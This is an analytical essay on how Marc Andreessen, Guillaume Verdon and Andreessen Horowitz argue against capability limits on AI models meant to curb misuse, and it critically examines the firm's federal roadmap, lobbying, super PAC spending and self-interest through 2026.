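# Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz and the accelerationists on AI misuse

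## The argument of Andreessen and Verdon against limiting AI models

Marc Andreessen is an American investor who co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm known as a16z that backs many AI startups. Guillaume Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google before co-founding Extropic, a startup that designs chips for running AI. Posting online as Beff Jezos, he and a few others founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Both men oppose limits on AI models meant to keep criminals, terrorists and hostile states from misusing them.

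Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems, cloning a voice for fraud, making sexual deepfakes or working out how to produce a weapon. Whether an AI system might do harm of its own accord is a separate dispute. A government can respond to misuse in three broad ways, and could combine them. Capability limits are rules or company decisions that restrict what a model can do, whether its maker releases it, or who may use it. Use-based regulation punishes harmful uses, mostly under existing laws, and does not restrict the building of models; a16z's slogan for it when addressing lawmakers is "regulate use, not development". AI-powered defence uses AI to find and fix weaknesses, detect attacks and recover from them.

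People who want to limit the capabilities of AI models argue that a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may give an ordinary criminal expert help. They also argue that for the worst harms, such as an engineered epidemic, prosecuting the criminal afterwards is too late. They worry especially about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the maker cannot recall them.

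### Andreessen's case in "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen made his case most fully in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that a16z published in June 2023. He takes up five fears about AI and rejects four. He considers the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because, he argues, a program has no wants and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He treats the fear that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation as cover for censorship. He thinks people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do, and that those who fear crippling inequality overlook that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone.

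Andreessen's argument about harmful speech is still relevant to misuse. He grants that every society forbids some content, and he names child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a framework for restricting the worst content exists, officials and pressure groups will demand that it cover more and more, and he calls this slippery slope an inevitability. If he is right, this is a reason against a company training its model to refuse help with weapons, since the same training methods can produce other refusals. His evidence, however, comes entirely from social media and speech moderation, and he offers no case in which a restriction on weapons information expanded to cover other content.

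Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He says there is "no question" about it and calls it nearly a tautology, because people have used every tool since fire and rocks for both good and bad ends. So he and those who want limits disagree about the remedy.

Andreessen first considers a ban on AI. He contrasts AI with plutonium, a physical material that is hard to get. AI is "math and code", which he calls the easiest material in the world to obtain, because thousands of free courses, papers and videos teach people how to build it and open-source versions multiply by the day. He argues that to stop the spread, a world government would have to monitor every computer and send armed men to seize rogue GPUs, the processors that run AI, and that oppression on this scale would leave no society to protect.

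This argument is strong against a total ban but much weaker against capability limits, most of which fall somewhere between the black helicopters Andreessen describes and no restriction at all. A rule that a company must test its largest model for dangerous biological knowledge before release would not affect a student with a laptop. The comparison with plutonium also leaves out hardware. Knowledge of how to build AI may be free, but training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, and anyone who imagines the police seizing GPUs has already accepted that there is hardware to seize. Andreessen could reply that others will soon release whatever the leading firms withhold, so limits only cause a delay. That may be true, but how long the delay would last and what harm it would do are factual questions that the comparison cannot settle.

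Andreessen's first alternative to a ban is pure use-based regulation, in which the state relies on existing criminal law. Hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, creating a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are all crimes, with or without AI. He first claims that existing laws cover most of the bad things anyone will do with AI, and a few lines later says he is not aware of a single proposed bad use that is legal. His argument does not depend on which is true because, in his view, legislators can ban a new bad use when one turns up.

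Andreessen wants the authorities to prevent AI-assisted crimes where they can, and he raises the objection that this might require a ban after all. He answers that AI can be used for defence. He argues that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of bad people also make it powerful in the hands of those whose job is to stop them, so he wants "major efforts" to use it in cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. For fake videos, he proposes cryptographic signatures, which people can use to prove who they are and that a recording is genuine. He notes that forgers had Photoshop before they had AI, and nobody banned Photoshop. This argument appeals to what the later debate calls marginal risk, the harm AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools.

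Andreessen concludes that if the effort now going into futile attempts to ban AI went into defence, a world full of AI would be much safer than the present one. But this assumes that defenders will prevail over attackers who have the same tools, which he asserts without argument. The assumption might well hold in one field and fail in another. A software company can patch millions of machines within days, but no one can immunise millions of people against a new respiratory virus that quickly.

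Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, raises a different doubt about who will build these defences. He observes that states ordinarily handle cyberdefence and biological defence, yet Andreessen resists government interference throughout the essay. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen welcomes the state as long as it pays companies and objects only when it regulates them.

### Who gains from regulation, and the race with China

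Andreessen's hostility to regulation rests on his view of who benefits from it. He borrows two categories from the economics of Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" are sincere reformers, who believed in the 1920s that alcohol was destroying society and now believe that AI may do so. "Bootleggers" are opportunists who profit from the restriction, as sellers of illegal liquor did during Prohibition. Andreessen says the AI bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to license only a few suppliers, which would protect them from startups and open-source competition. He also includes researchers and campaigners whose salaries depend on alarm about AI.

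Andreessen argues that the bootleggers win because they are opportunists and the Baptists are naive reformers. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. He concludes that even when the Baptists are right about the danger, their cause ends up serving the bootleggers.

Anyone who drafts a licensing scheme should take this warning about how rules go wrong seriously. But it does not show that a given limit would fail to reduce misuse, and Andreessen concedes that attacking motives is not enough. The argument also applies to Andreessen himself, who invests in AI startups and profits when they go unregulated. Jacobs complains that he never examines his own motives.

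The last argument concerns China. Andreessen writes that the greatest risk of all is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. He says that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to export that model through its 5G networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. He proposes the strategy he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." This argument bears on misuse because a hostile state could itself misuse AI, and American limits do not bind it.

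Still, the argument is hard to reconcile with the one about plutonium. If AI is like air and will be everywhere, it will be in China too, and open-source models will help it get there. The two claims are consistent only if dominance means something other than keeping the technology from rivals. That seems to be what Andreessen means, since he wants Western AI to prevail everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself", which means outbuilding and outselling rivals. This goal will do little to reassure people worried about a hostile intelligence service with a powerful downloaded model.

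The essay closes with a five-part plan, which includes no requirements for companies to meet before they release a model. Andreessen wants big AI companies to be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, but not to form a government-protected cartel. He wants startups to have the same freedom and no government assistance, and open-source AI to spread without regulatory barriers. He also wants governments and the private sector to work together in each area of risk to make society's defences as strong as possible. This partly answers Jacobs's question about who will do the work, although Andreessen gives no budget and names no agency. Finally, he says governments, the private sector and the scientific establishment should work together to secure Western dominance over China.

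### The "murder" claim

Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen makes the case against limits harsher by turning it into a moral accusation. He writes that AI can save lives, including by preventing deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any deceleration of AI will cost lives, and he calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but someone prevented that AI from existing.

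The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas and not bad people. He says a campaign against technology has gone by names such as "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Another enemy is the precautionary principle, roughly the presumption that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Andreessen says that it would have stopped nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and he blames it for the West's failure to build nuclear power plants. Early in 2023, in an online conversation with the founders of e/acc, he similarly complained that the principle gives the moral credit to people who fight progress, according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough typed transcript.

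The murder claim counts only the deaths caused by slowing AI. Suppose that a limit on AI causes D deaths by delaying medical advances and prevents M deaths from misuse. The limit saves lives on balance if M is greater than D, but Andreessen considers only D. If people who slow AI are responsible for the deaths that faster AI would have prevented, then people who block a safeguard are also responsible for the deaths it would have prevented. The claim also covers "any deceleration", though limits differ greatly in how much they delay medical research. A rule that keeps a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas presumably delays cancer research very little.

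Andreessen does not address this objection in the manifesto, but his writings suggest a reply. If AI is also the best defence against misuse, slowing it down weakens the defenders, and M may be smaller than it looks or even negative. More generally, he believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. The nuclear example also illustrates a fair point, that the victims of excessive caution are hard to see and regulators tend to overlook them.

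The reply works only if the earlier premise about defenders holds, so the manifesto makes the June essay's argument more indignant but doesn't strengthen it. Jacobs, writing about that essay, argues that progress in one field does not offset misery in another, because social life is not double-entry bookkeeping. That goes too far, since every public health authority weighs lives against lives. But the objection does highlight that misuse usually kills different people from those a new drug saves.

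### Verdon's route through physics

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints", which begins with Verdon's account, @BasedBeffJezos. Verdon had announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. Many of the people who worry about AI came from that movement. Verdon ran the account anonymously until Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023.

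The founders of e/acc concluded early on that the thing to fear was the remedy proposed for misuse. In the early 2023 conversation on diyhpl.us, the co-founder who calls himself bayeslord recalled that a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had unsettled him. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* asks what would follow if some invention let small groups devastate civilisation. In bayeslord's paraphrase, which he admitted was loose, Bostrom's remedy was global surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. Andreessen expresses much the same fear when he pictures a world government watching every computer.

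In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), Jezos and bayeslord tried to derive a morality from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They started from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how life arose. On this theory, matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and gives it off as heat, and arrangements that do this well, including living things, are exponentially more likely to occur. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), Verdon gave the example that a person produces far more heat than a rock of the same mass.

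Evolution is then a special case, and intelligence is a way for organisms to find more fuel. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs those resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. Accelerating means going along with the "will of the universe".

Jezos and bayeslord make a separate argument in their notes that bears more directly on regulation. It is based on a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation makes companies, products and policies more alike, which reduces variance and slows society's adaptation. They also argue that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, and that whoever corrupts the few people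 at the top corrupts everything below them.

The physics does not support the morality, because the fact that something tends to happen does not make it good, and no theorem about heat can change that. A reader who commented on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The variance argument is better because it starts from the modest assumption that people want society to adapt. But it also assumes that the population survives the bad outcomes that variance produces.

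The physicist Steve Hsu raised a version of this objection in an interview with Verdon that the podcast Manifold posted in July 2026. Hsu suggested that cautious people would accept all the variance if they could first reduce the chance of the very worst outcomes. Verdon answered that this is impossible because disruptive inventions are also rare extreme events, and that a society that suppresses such events becomes rigid and eventually breaks.

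This exchange is very important for misuse because capability limits are meant to remove the bad extreme and keep the good one. A model might refuse to help make a virus more contagious but still answer other questions in biology. Verdon's answer is a reason not to freeze AI as a whole, but it gives little reason to think that such a narrow refusal must fail.

### Markets, weapons and the "Second Amendment for AI"

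Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He argued that liable customers will avoid unreliable products, so the market will favour AI that is safe and does what its users want. This argument has some force for defective products but not for misuse, because a model that writes flawless fraudulent letters does what a fraudster wants. Fridman also read out four proposals from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. Verdon called the proposed share of research budgets to be spent on safety arbitrary and expected independent auditors to appear without compulsion. He passed over the proposal closest to a capability limit, that companies adopt safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities in their models.

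Verdon instead warns that if large AI firms and the government draw too close, they may form a cartel with a monopoly on AI and absolute power over everyone else. Even if its leaders meant well, he says, someone worse could take it over. He compares spreading out control of AI to error correction in quantum computers, where engineers spread information over many parts so that no single fault destroys it. He therefore supports open models and, in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), opposes any scheme that would register GPUs like guns or give the government hidden access to the hardware.

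The same fear lies behind Guillaume Verdon's call for a "Second Amendment for AI", a phrase that Reason used in the title of its December 2024 interview with him. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms. Verdon wants an equivalent right to computing power, and he wants free speech to cover what AI systems produce. He told Manifold that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that the gap between citizens and central powers should be smaller, since a government that alone possessed AI would use it to rule. The analogy also shows the danger of his proposal, because a right to arms may protect citizens from a tyrant but also arms some murderers. Rough equality of power deters rivals who have something to lose, and not every terrorist does.

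Verdon has given two answers on weapons and crime. The first is that the danger comes mainly from the people who study it. In the AlphaGrowth recording he argued that a free market would not lead people to look for new viruses, because there is no profit in them, whereas safety researchers do look for them. He blamed such research for Covid-19, whose origin remains in dispute. In 2026 he told Manifold that people who dwell on bioweapons or cyberattacks help to bring them about. This answer does not account for attackers who want to cause harm for its own sake and need no encouragement from researchers.

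His other answer is close to Andreessen's. Verdon told Manifold that he detests the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, because he regards the weapons as purely destructive and thinks intelligence on the whole creates order. He admitted that people can use AI to cause chaos, but said the remedy is better AI that hardens computer networks and biological systems in a permanent contest with attackers. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because defenders can't harden a system against attacks that nobody has studied.

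He has softened a little on the role of the state. In the same interview he said that he once wanted pure decentralisation but now sees a need for some balance, perhaps with a few simple rules from the top, much as a central bank sets one interest rate. For now, he thinks "no regulation is best" until people understand how the technology works.

### Where the two men agree and differ

In the early 2023 conversation on diyhpl.us, Andreessen described himself as an un-ironic accelerationist, said that society needed to push growth as hard as possible, and asked whether that was e/acc. Verdon replied that Andreessen had it exactly right. On misuse, they agree on most practical points. Both accept that bad people will use AI, rely on defenders with better AI to counter them, and think that an alliance of big companies and government is more dangerous than open models.

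But their reasons differ. Andreessen argues from human welfare, meaning lives and living standards, and insists that machines serve people. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life and measure progress by the growth of civilisation and intelligence. Good evidence that a limit would prevent more deaths than it caused might therefore persuade Andreessen, but it would not affect their thermodynamic argument.

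They also disagree about the role of the state. Andreessen wants it to prosecute crimes, build defences with private firms and help the West to "absolute global dominance". Verdon told Manifold that governments are the last people he wants in charge of AI, and that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability between any two parties, countries included. On their stated views, Andreessen wants the West to have a decisive lead, while Verdon wants a rough balance between nations.

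## What Andreessen Horowitz asks of lawmakers

In his essays, Andreessen tells lawmakers more about what to avoid than what to enact. Drafting proposals falls to a16z's policy staff, chiefly Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer. They now ask for more law than Andreessen thought necessary in 2023, but they still oppose nearly every rule that would bind a developer before anyone has used its model to do harm.

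### How use-based regulation works

In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) explain the slogan "regulate use, not development" by comparing AI with computers. They write that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law prohibits people from using one to hurt someone else.

Under this approach, a person or company that uses AI to break the law is liable under existing laws, such as those against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade practices, and cannot plead that the AI did it. The state acts once someone has committed or attempted an offence. Developers are liable for their own wrongdoing, such as lying to customers or negligence, but they have almost no duties to the state before they release a model. They do not need a licence, and they do not have to test for dangerous abilities, hire an auditor or file a safety plan.

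The comparison with computers is selective. American law dictates a good deal about how companies build cars and aircraft, and a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. McCune prefers to compare AI with nuclear power. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from September 2025, he said that the United States had gained only two or three new nuclear plants in the 50 years since it set up its nuclear regulators, a result nobody had intended. That is a real warning about licensing, but people fly more than ever in aircraft that a regulator had to certify, so requiring approval before sale does not always stop an industry from growing.

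Suppose a man clones the voice of a company's finance director and persuades a clerk to transfer $200,000. Under a16z's approach, prosecutors charge him with wire fraud, just as they would if he had hired a mimic, and the company sues him for the money. The firm that made the voice model is legally responsible only if it broke a general rule, for example by advertising the product for impersonation. If the victim sues that firm for negligence, a16z proposes in its main legislative plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, that the judge consider any safeguards the firm adopted in good faith.

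Suppose the state also has a law that puts safety duties on developers. Before release, the firm must work out how people might use its model for impersonation, add safeguards such as checking that the speaker agreed to the cloning, and keep records. The caller is still guilty of fraud, but the attorney general can also fine the firm for skipping these steps, even if nobody has lost money. The consent check might also have prevented the call.

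Perault doubts that such duties achieve much. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation from spring 2026, he said that an impact assessment might prevent fraud in some circumstances but that the chances are "pretty small". He expects more from penalties, which give companies a reason to take precautions on their own. He is probably right about assessments, since writing one doesn't by itself stop anyone from committing fraud. But a consent check changes what the product will do, and penalties for fraud give the voice-cloning firm little reason to add one if only the caller is liable.

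Fraud is also the case that best suits a16z's position. The loss is limited, a court can order the thief to repay it, and frauds are common enough for lawmakers to see which rules work. The developer laws that a16z has fought hardest would not apply to this fraud, because legislators wrote them for catastrophes.

### The Senate forums and California's SB 1047

McCune dates the political fight to 2023, when AI company chief executives told senators they wanted regulation and speculated about disaster, which he says "spooked Capitol Hill". He also says powerful officials in the Biden administration told a16z they expected only two or three companies to compete in AI and wanted to control them tightly. On a podcast in July 2023, Andreessen repeated his complaint about a cartel of big companies, and an a16z spokesperson declined to tell Fortune (2023) which companies he meant.

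That October, Andreessen made his case to senators at one of the closed AI Insight Forums held by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. At a later session, the legal researcher Arnold (2023) gave senators a more mixed view of existing law in *AI Insight Forum*. Arnold expected liability law to work well by default in some respects, but said that AI would pose unusual challenges for it in others.

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz published the Little Tech Agenda, promising to speak for startups in Washington. McCune sums up its main point as the difference between five people in a garage and a trillion-dollar company with a compliance team of a thousand. By then the firm was fighting SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down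 and hire outside auditors. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. a16z argued that the burden would fall on startups and open-source developers.

The garage example is a poor argument against a bill with that threshold, because a firm that can spend $100 million training one model can pay for an auditor. Perault made a better argument on the 2025 podcast. He said people often try to reassure him that some rule will apply to only three or five companies, but that a16z does not want a frontier with so few companies. Rules that begin at the frontier could discourage a growing startup from trying to reach it. How much depends on the cost of compliance, and neither the Action Plan recommendations nor the roadmap gives a figure for that.

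Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. This was a victory for a16z, but Newsom did not adopt the firm's principle. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency and safety reports.

### The moratorium and the super PAC

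In March 2025 a16z sent the White House its advice on the AI Action Plan. It urged the government to "regulate harms, not AI model development", and asked that the federal government take the lead on AI models and leave the states to police harmful conduct within their borders. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. This moratorium was broader than a16z's proposal, because it also covered many state laws aimed at particular uses of AI. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

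In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Fortune (2025) reported that the group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that a16z also funds and that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. McCune justified the new super PAC by warning that the wrong policies risked "ceding the future of AI".

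President Trump then used an executive order to attempt part of what Congress had refused to do. In the order, dated 11 December 2025, he threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI on their own and directed the attorney general to challenge their laws in court. The order still let states enforce "existing, generally applicable law", as the Cato Institute notes. This exception is close to a16z's distinction between using AI and building it.

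### The roadmap of December 2025

a16z released its roadmap on the Wednesday of the following week, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*, which makes the date 17 December 2025. It has nine pillars. Four of them concern public spending on workers, infrastructure and research, and the government's own use of AI. The other five set out what a16z would accept as regulation.

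The first pillar would put the slogan into law. Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to state explicitly that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply when someone uses AI. The firm wants the Justice Department and other agencies to map how these laws work in AI cases, identify gaps and recommend "targeted fixes". It also wants Congress to give agencies the money, staff and technical expertise to bring cases. It says any new law should address marginal risk.

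In 2023 Andreessen wrote "We don't even need new laws", though he allowed that legislators could ban a new bad use if one appeared. The roadmap would have the Justice Department investigate whether new laws are needed. The change was gradual, since a16z's advice of March 2025 had already mentioned filling gaps in the law.

The second pillar, on children, moves further from the slogan. a16z would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent, and give parents of teenagers controls over content and hours of use. Providers would have to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and not to a licensed professional. They would also need written protocols for users who talk of suicide, including how the service will refuse to explain methods. That last duty is a small capability limit, because it restricts what the product will say before anyone is hurt. Andreessen argued in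 2023 that restrictions on the worst content inevitably spread, but his firm evidently thinks lawmakers can require this refusal without that happening. The firm would need a further reason to argue that they cannot also require AI services to refuse instructions for making nerve gas.

In the third pillar, on national security, a16z suggests that a technical federal office could test and benchmark what AI can contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and whether it can evade human control. The office would consult independent experts. The firm says that "capabilities should be managed based on evidence, not headlines", so it accepts that some may need managing. But it does not say what should happen if the office finds that a model can help someone make a weapon. It proposes no duty on developers to submit models before release and no power to delay or restrict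 them, so the office could warn a company but would have to leave the decision to it. The rest of the pillar is a plan for cyberdefence.

The fourth pillar would make developers of base models publish "AI model facts", which a16z likens to nutrition labels. These are:

- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
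- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. The list may help customers choose a product, but it contains almost nothing about misuse. A developer could complete it without revealing whether it had tested if the model would help with weapons, or what it had found. a16z argues that broader mandates would burden startups and might violate constitutional limits on compelled speech.

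The fifth pillar divides the work between governments. Congress would govern model development, because models cross state lines, and the states would punish harmful uses and continue to hear claims for damages. a16z also defends this division on constitutional grounds, arguing that a state that sets rules for building models risks regulating the whole national market. This argument has no bearing on whether model development should be regulated at all.

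Preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, is therefore the most consequential request in the roadmap. a16z has said elsewhere that Congress should make the laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models, which sounds like regulating development. But the only general duty it proposes for developers at the federal level is the list of model facts. If Congress preempted state laws and enacted only that, neither federal nor state law would require safety testing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes this objection in *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, arguing that a weak federal standard works as a moratorium on stronger state laws. a16z's best reply is that Congress could add duties later if tests revealed a danger. That is true, but Congress is slow, and the states could do nothing until it acted.

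a16z's staff still flatly oppose licences for building models, mandatory audits and impact assessments, and blanket bans on AI for under-18s. They are also wary of official benchmarks. McCune argued in spring 2026 that if the ten biggest labs devise tests for a regulator to approve, they can shape the rules so that no startup can compete.

### New York, Congress and the 2026 midterms

New York's legislature had also passed the RAISE Act, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after pressing lawmakers to soften it. Alex Bores, who helped write the law, ran for Congress and lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network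 with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

News reports usually say that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), an official filing, lists half of that money as a single $25 million payment from a16z's management company in February 2026, with $12.5 million attributed to each founder. They had given the same amounts in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the total raised by the network's committees at $80.8 million, so the $50 million is more than three-fifths of it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

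The network itself claimed a larger sum in April 2026, announcing that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot check the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

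a16z's ordinary lobbying costs far less. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, puts it at $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, for AI, digital assets and other issues together. The firm's political donations for all causes came to at least $115.5 million in this election cycle, on a New York Times count that Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports. Its access may be worth more than either. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call McCune before anyone else outside government when they consider moves on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

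The AI networks' spending achieved little in the general election. Leading the Future's network put about $5 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, its largest bet on a competitive seat, and its candidate lost by more than four points to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the other Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races also lost, and Democrats won control of Congress. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat even after the crypto industry, whose political spending was the model for Leading the Future, spent $64 million to stop him (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). But voters had data centres in mind, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks about testing AI models for weapons risks.

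The main bipartisan proposal in the House would give a16z part of what it wants. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

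a16z has long asked for the first half of this bargain and argued against the second. Its usual complaint about startups without lawyers has little force against audits of four giants, though McCune's worry that big labs will shape the tests would still apply. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late November tech companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, and Congress was considering a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor in the usual sense is a minimum that states may exceed, which would defeat the purpose of a16z's fifth pillar.

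### The charge of self-interest

Critics attribute a16z's position to its stakes in the companies that the rules would bind. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) names Andreessen and Horowitz among a small group of companies and donors that have spent over $180 million to get the AI policies they prefer. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), from the watchdog group The Midas Project, surveys 18 of the firm's "most notorious" investments, including companion apps linked to suicide and a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models, 96% of which target identifiable women.

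Johnston's most detailed case is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from a16z in October 2025. The company runs thousands of fake social media accounts from racks of real phones, so that platforms and users mistake AI-generated advertisements for posts by real people. Its founder described older people as the best niche for AI content. He also said the supplement advertising he used to produce "should definitely be like kind of illegal".

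a16z did not respond to Johnston, but it has answered the general charge. Its funds last 10 to 20 years, it says in the roadmap, so it needs durable markets and trustworthy products, and a boom that ended in unsafe or misleading AI would be a failure for its investors. Perault made the same point on the 2025 podcast, where he said that scams and corroded communities are not in the firm's financial interest.

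This answer works best for products that harm the people who pay for them, but misuse mostly harms other people. Doublespeed's customers are advertisers, who get what they paid for. The people its accounts deceive are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. The length of a fund is also weak evidence about any one investment in it, because venture capitalists expect most of their bets to fail and a few to pay for the rest. A firm that manages over $100 billion can easily absorb a $1 million loss on a bot farm.

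The critics have shown that a16z profits from light regulation and that its long investment horizon did not stop it from investing in businesses built on deception. They have not shown how typical these businesses are of its investments, because Johnston chose the worst ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It pays for the opposing campaign and might gain from rules that its smaller rivals find costly, as Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers would predict. But Andreessen's own side includes the president of OpenAI, which makes it harder to present Leading the Future as the voice of Little Tech.

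None of this settles whether a16z is right. Whether an audit prevents fraud doesn't depend on who pays the lobbyists, and motive matters mainly where lawmakers have to take the firm's word, as they do on the cost of compliance. The survey is relevant to the argument, though, because Johnston says that many of the companies broke rules they knew about or designed products to exploit gaps in consumer protection. If so, a16z can identify some of these gaps from its own investments without waiting for the Justice Department to find them. American law already forbids deceptive health claims, so if advertisements like the supplement ones are common, the problem is enforcement, for which a16z itself wants larger budgets.

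Most of these cases support strict use-based regulation more than capability limits. A company does not need a frontier model to run fake accounts from a rack of phones, and no test for weapons knowledge would have stopped it. The deepfake platform is the exception, because the harm begins when the models are distributed, and a law that applies only after each user offends would address it late.

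## Whether existing law and AI-powered defence can contain misuse

Andreessen said in 2023 that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was legal. He was wrong about sexual deepfakes in much of the United States. Federal law already prohibited sexual images of real children, including doctored ones, but no federal crime clearly covered a fake nude of an adult, and state laws varied widely. Congress filled the gap with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Congress acted partly because of cases like Elliston Berry's. She was a 14-year-old in Texas when a classmate used AI to turn her ordinary photos into nudes.

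The Act generally makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, even if the image is fake. The penalty is up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a child. Platforms that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

Andreessen would probably reply that the Act bans a use of AI, and that he always allowed for new bans of that kind. That is fair, since the Act places no duty on companies that build image models and does not even forbid someone to make a deepfake and keep it. But sexual deepfakes began to spread online in late 2017, so Congress took more than seven years to act. If lawmakers wait for a bad use to appear before banning it, there will be some delay, and the ban will come too late for the first victims.

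Even where a law seems to apply, a conviction may not follow. In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Kramer admitted it the next month, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. But in June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party did not recognise it, so the acquittal may have had little to do with AI.

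### Whether punishment deters

Punishment deters only people who expect to face it. A criminal who weighs the risks will hold back if the chance of conviction multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If that chance is close to zero, a longer sentence makes little difference.

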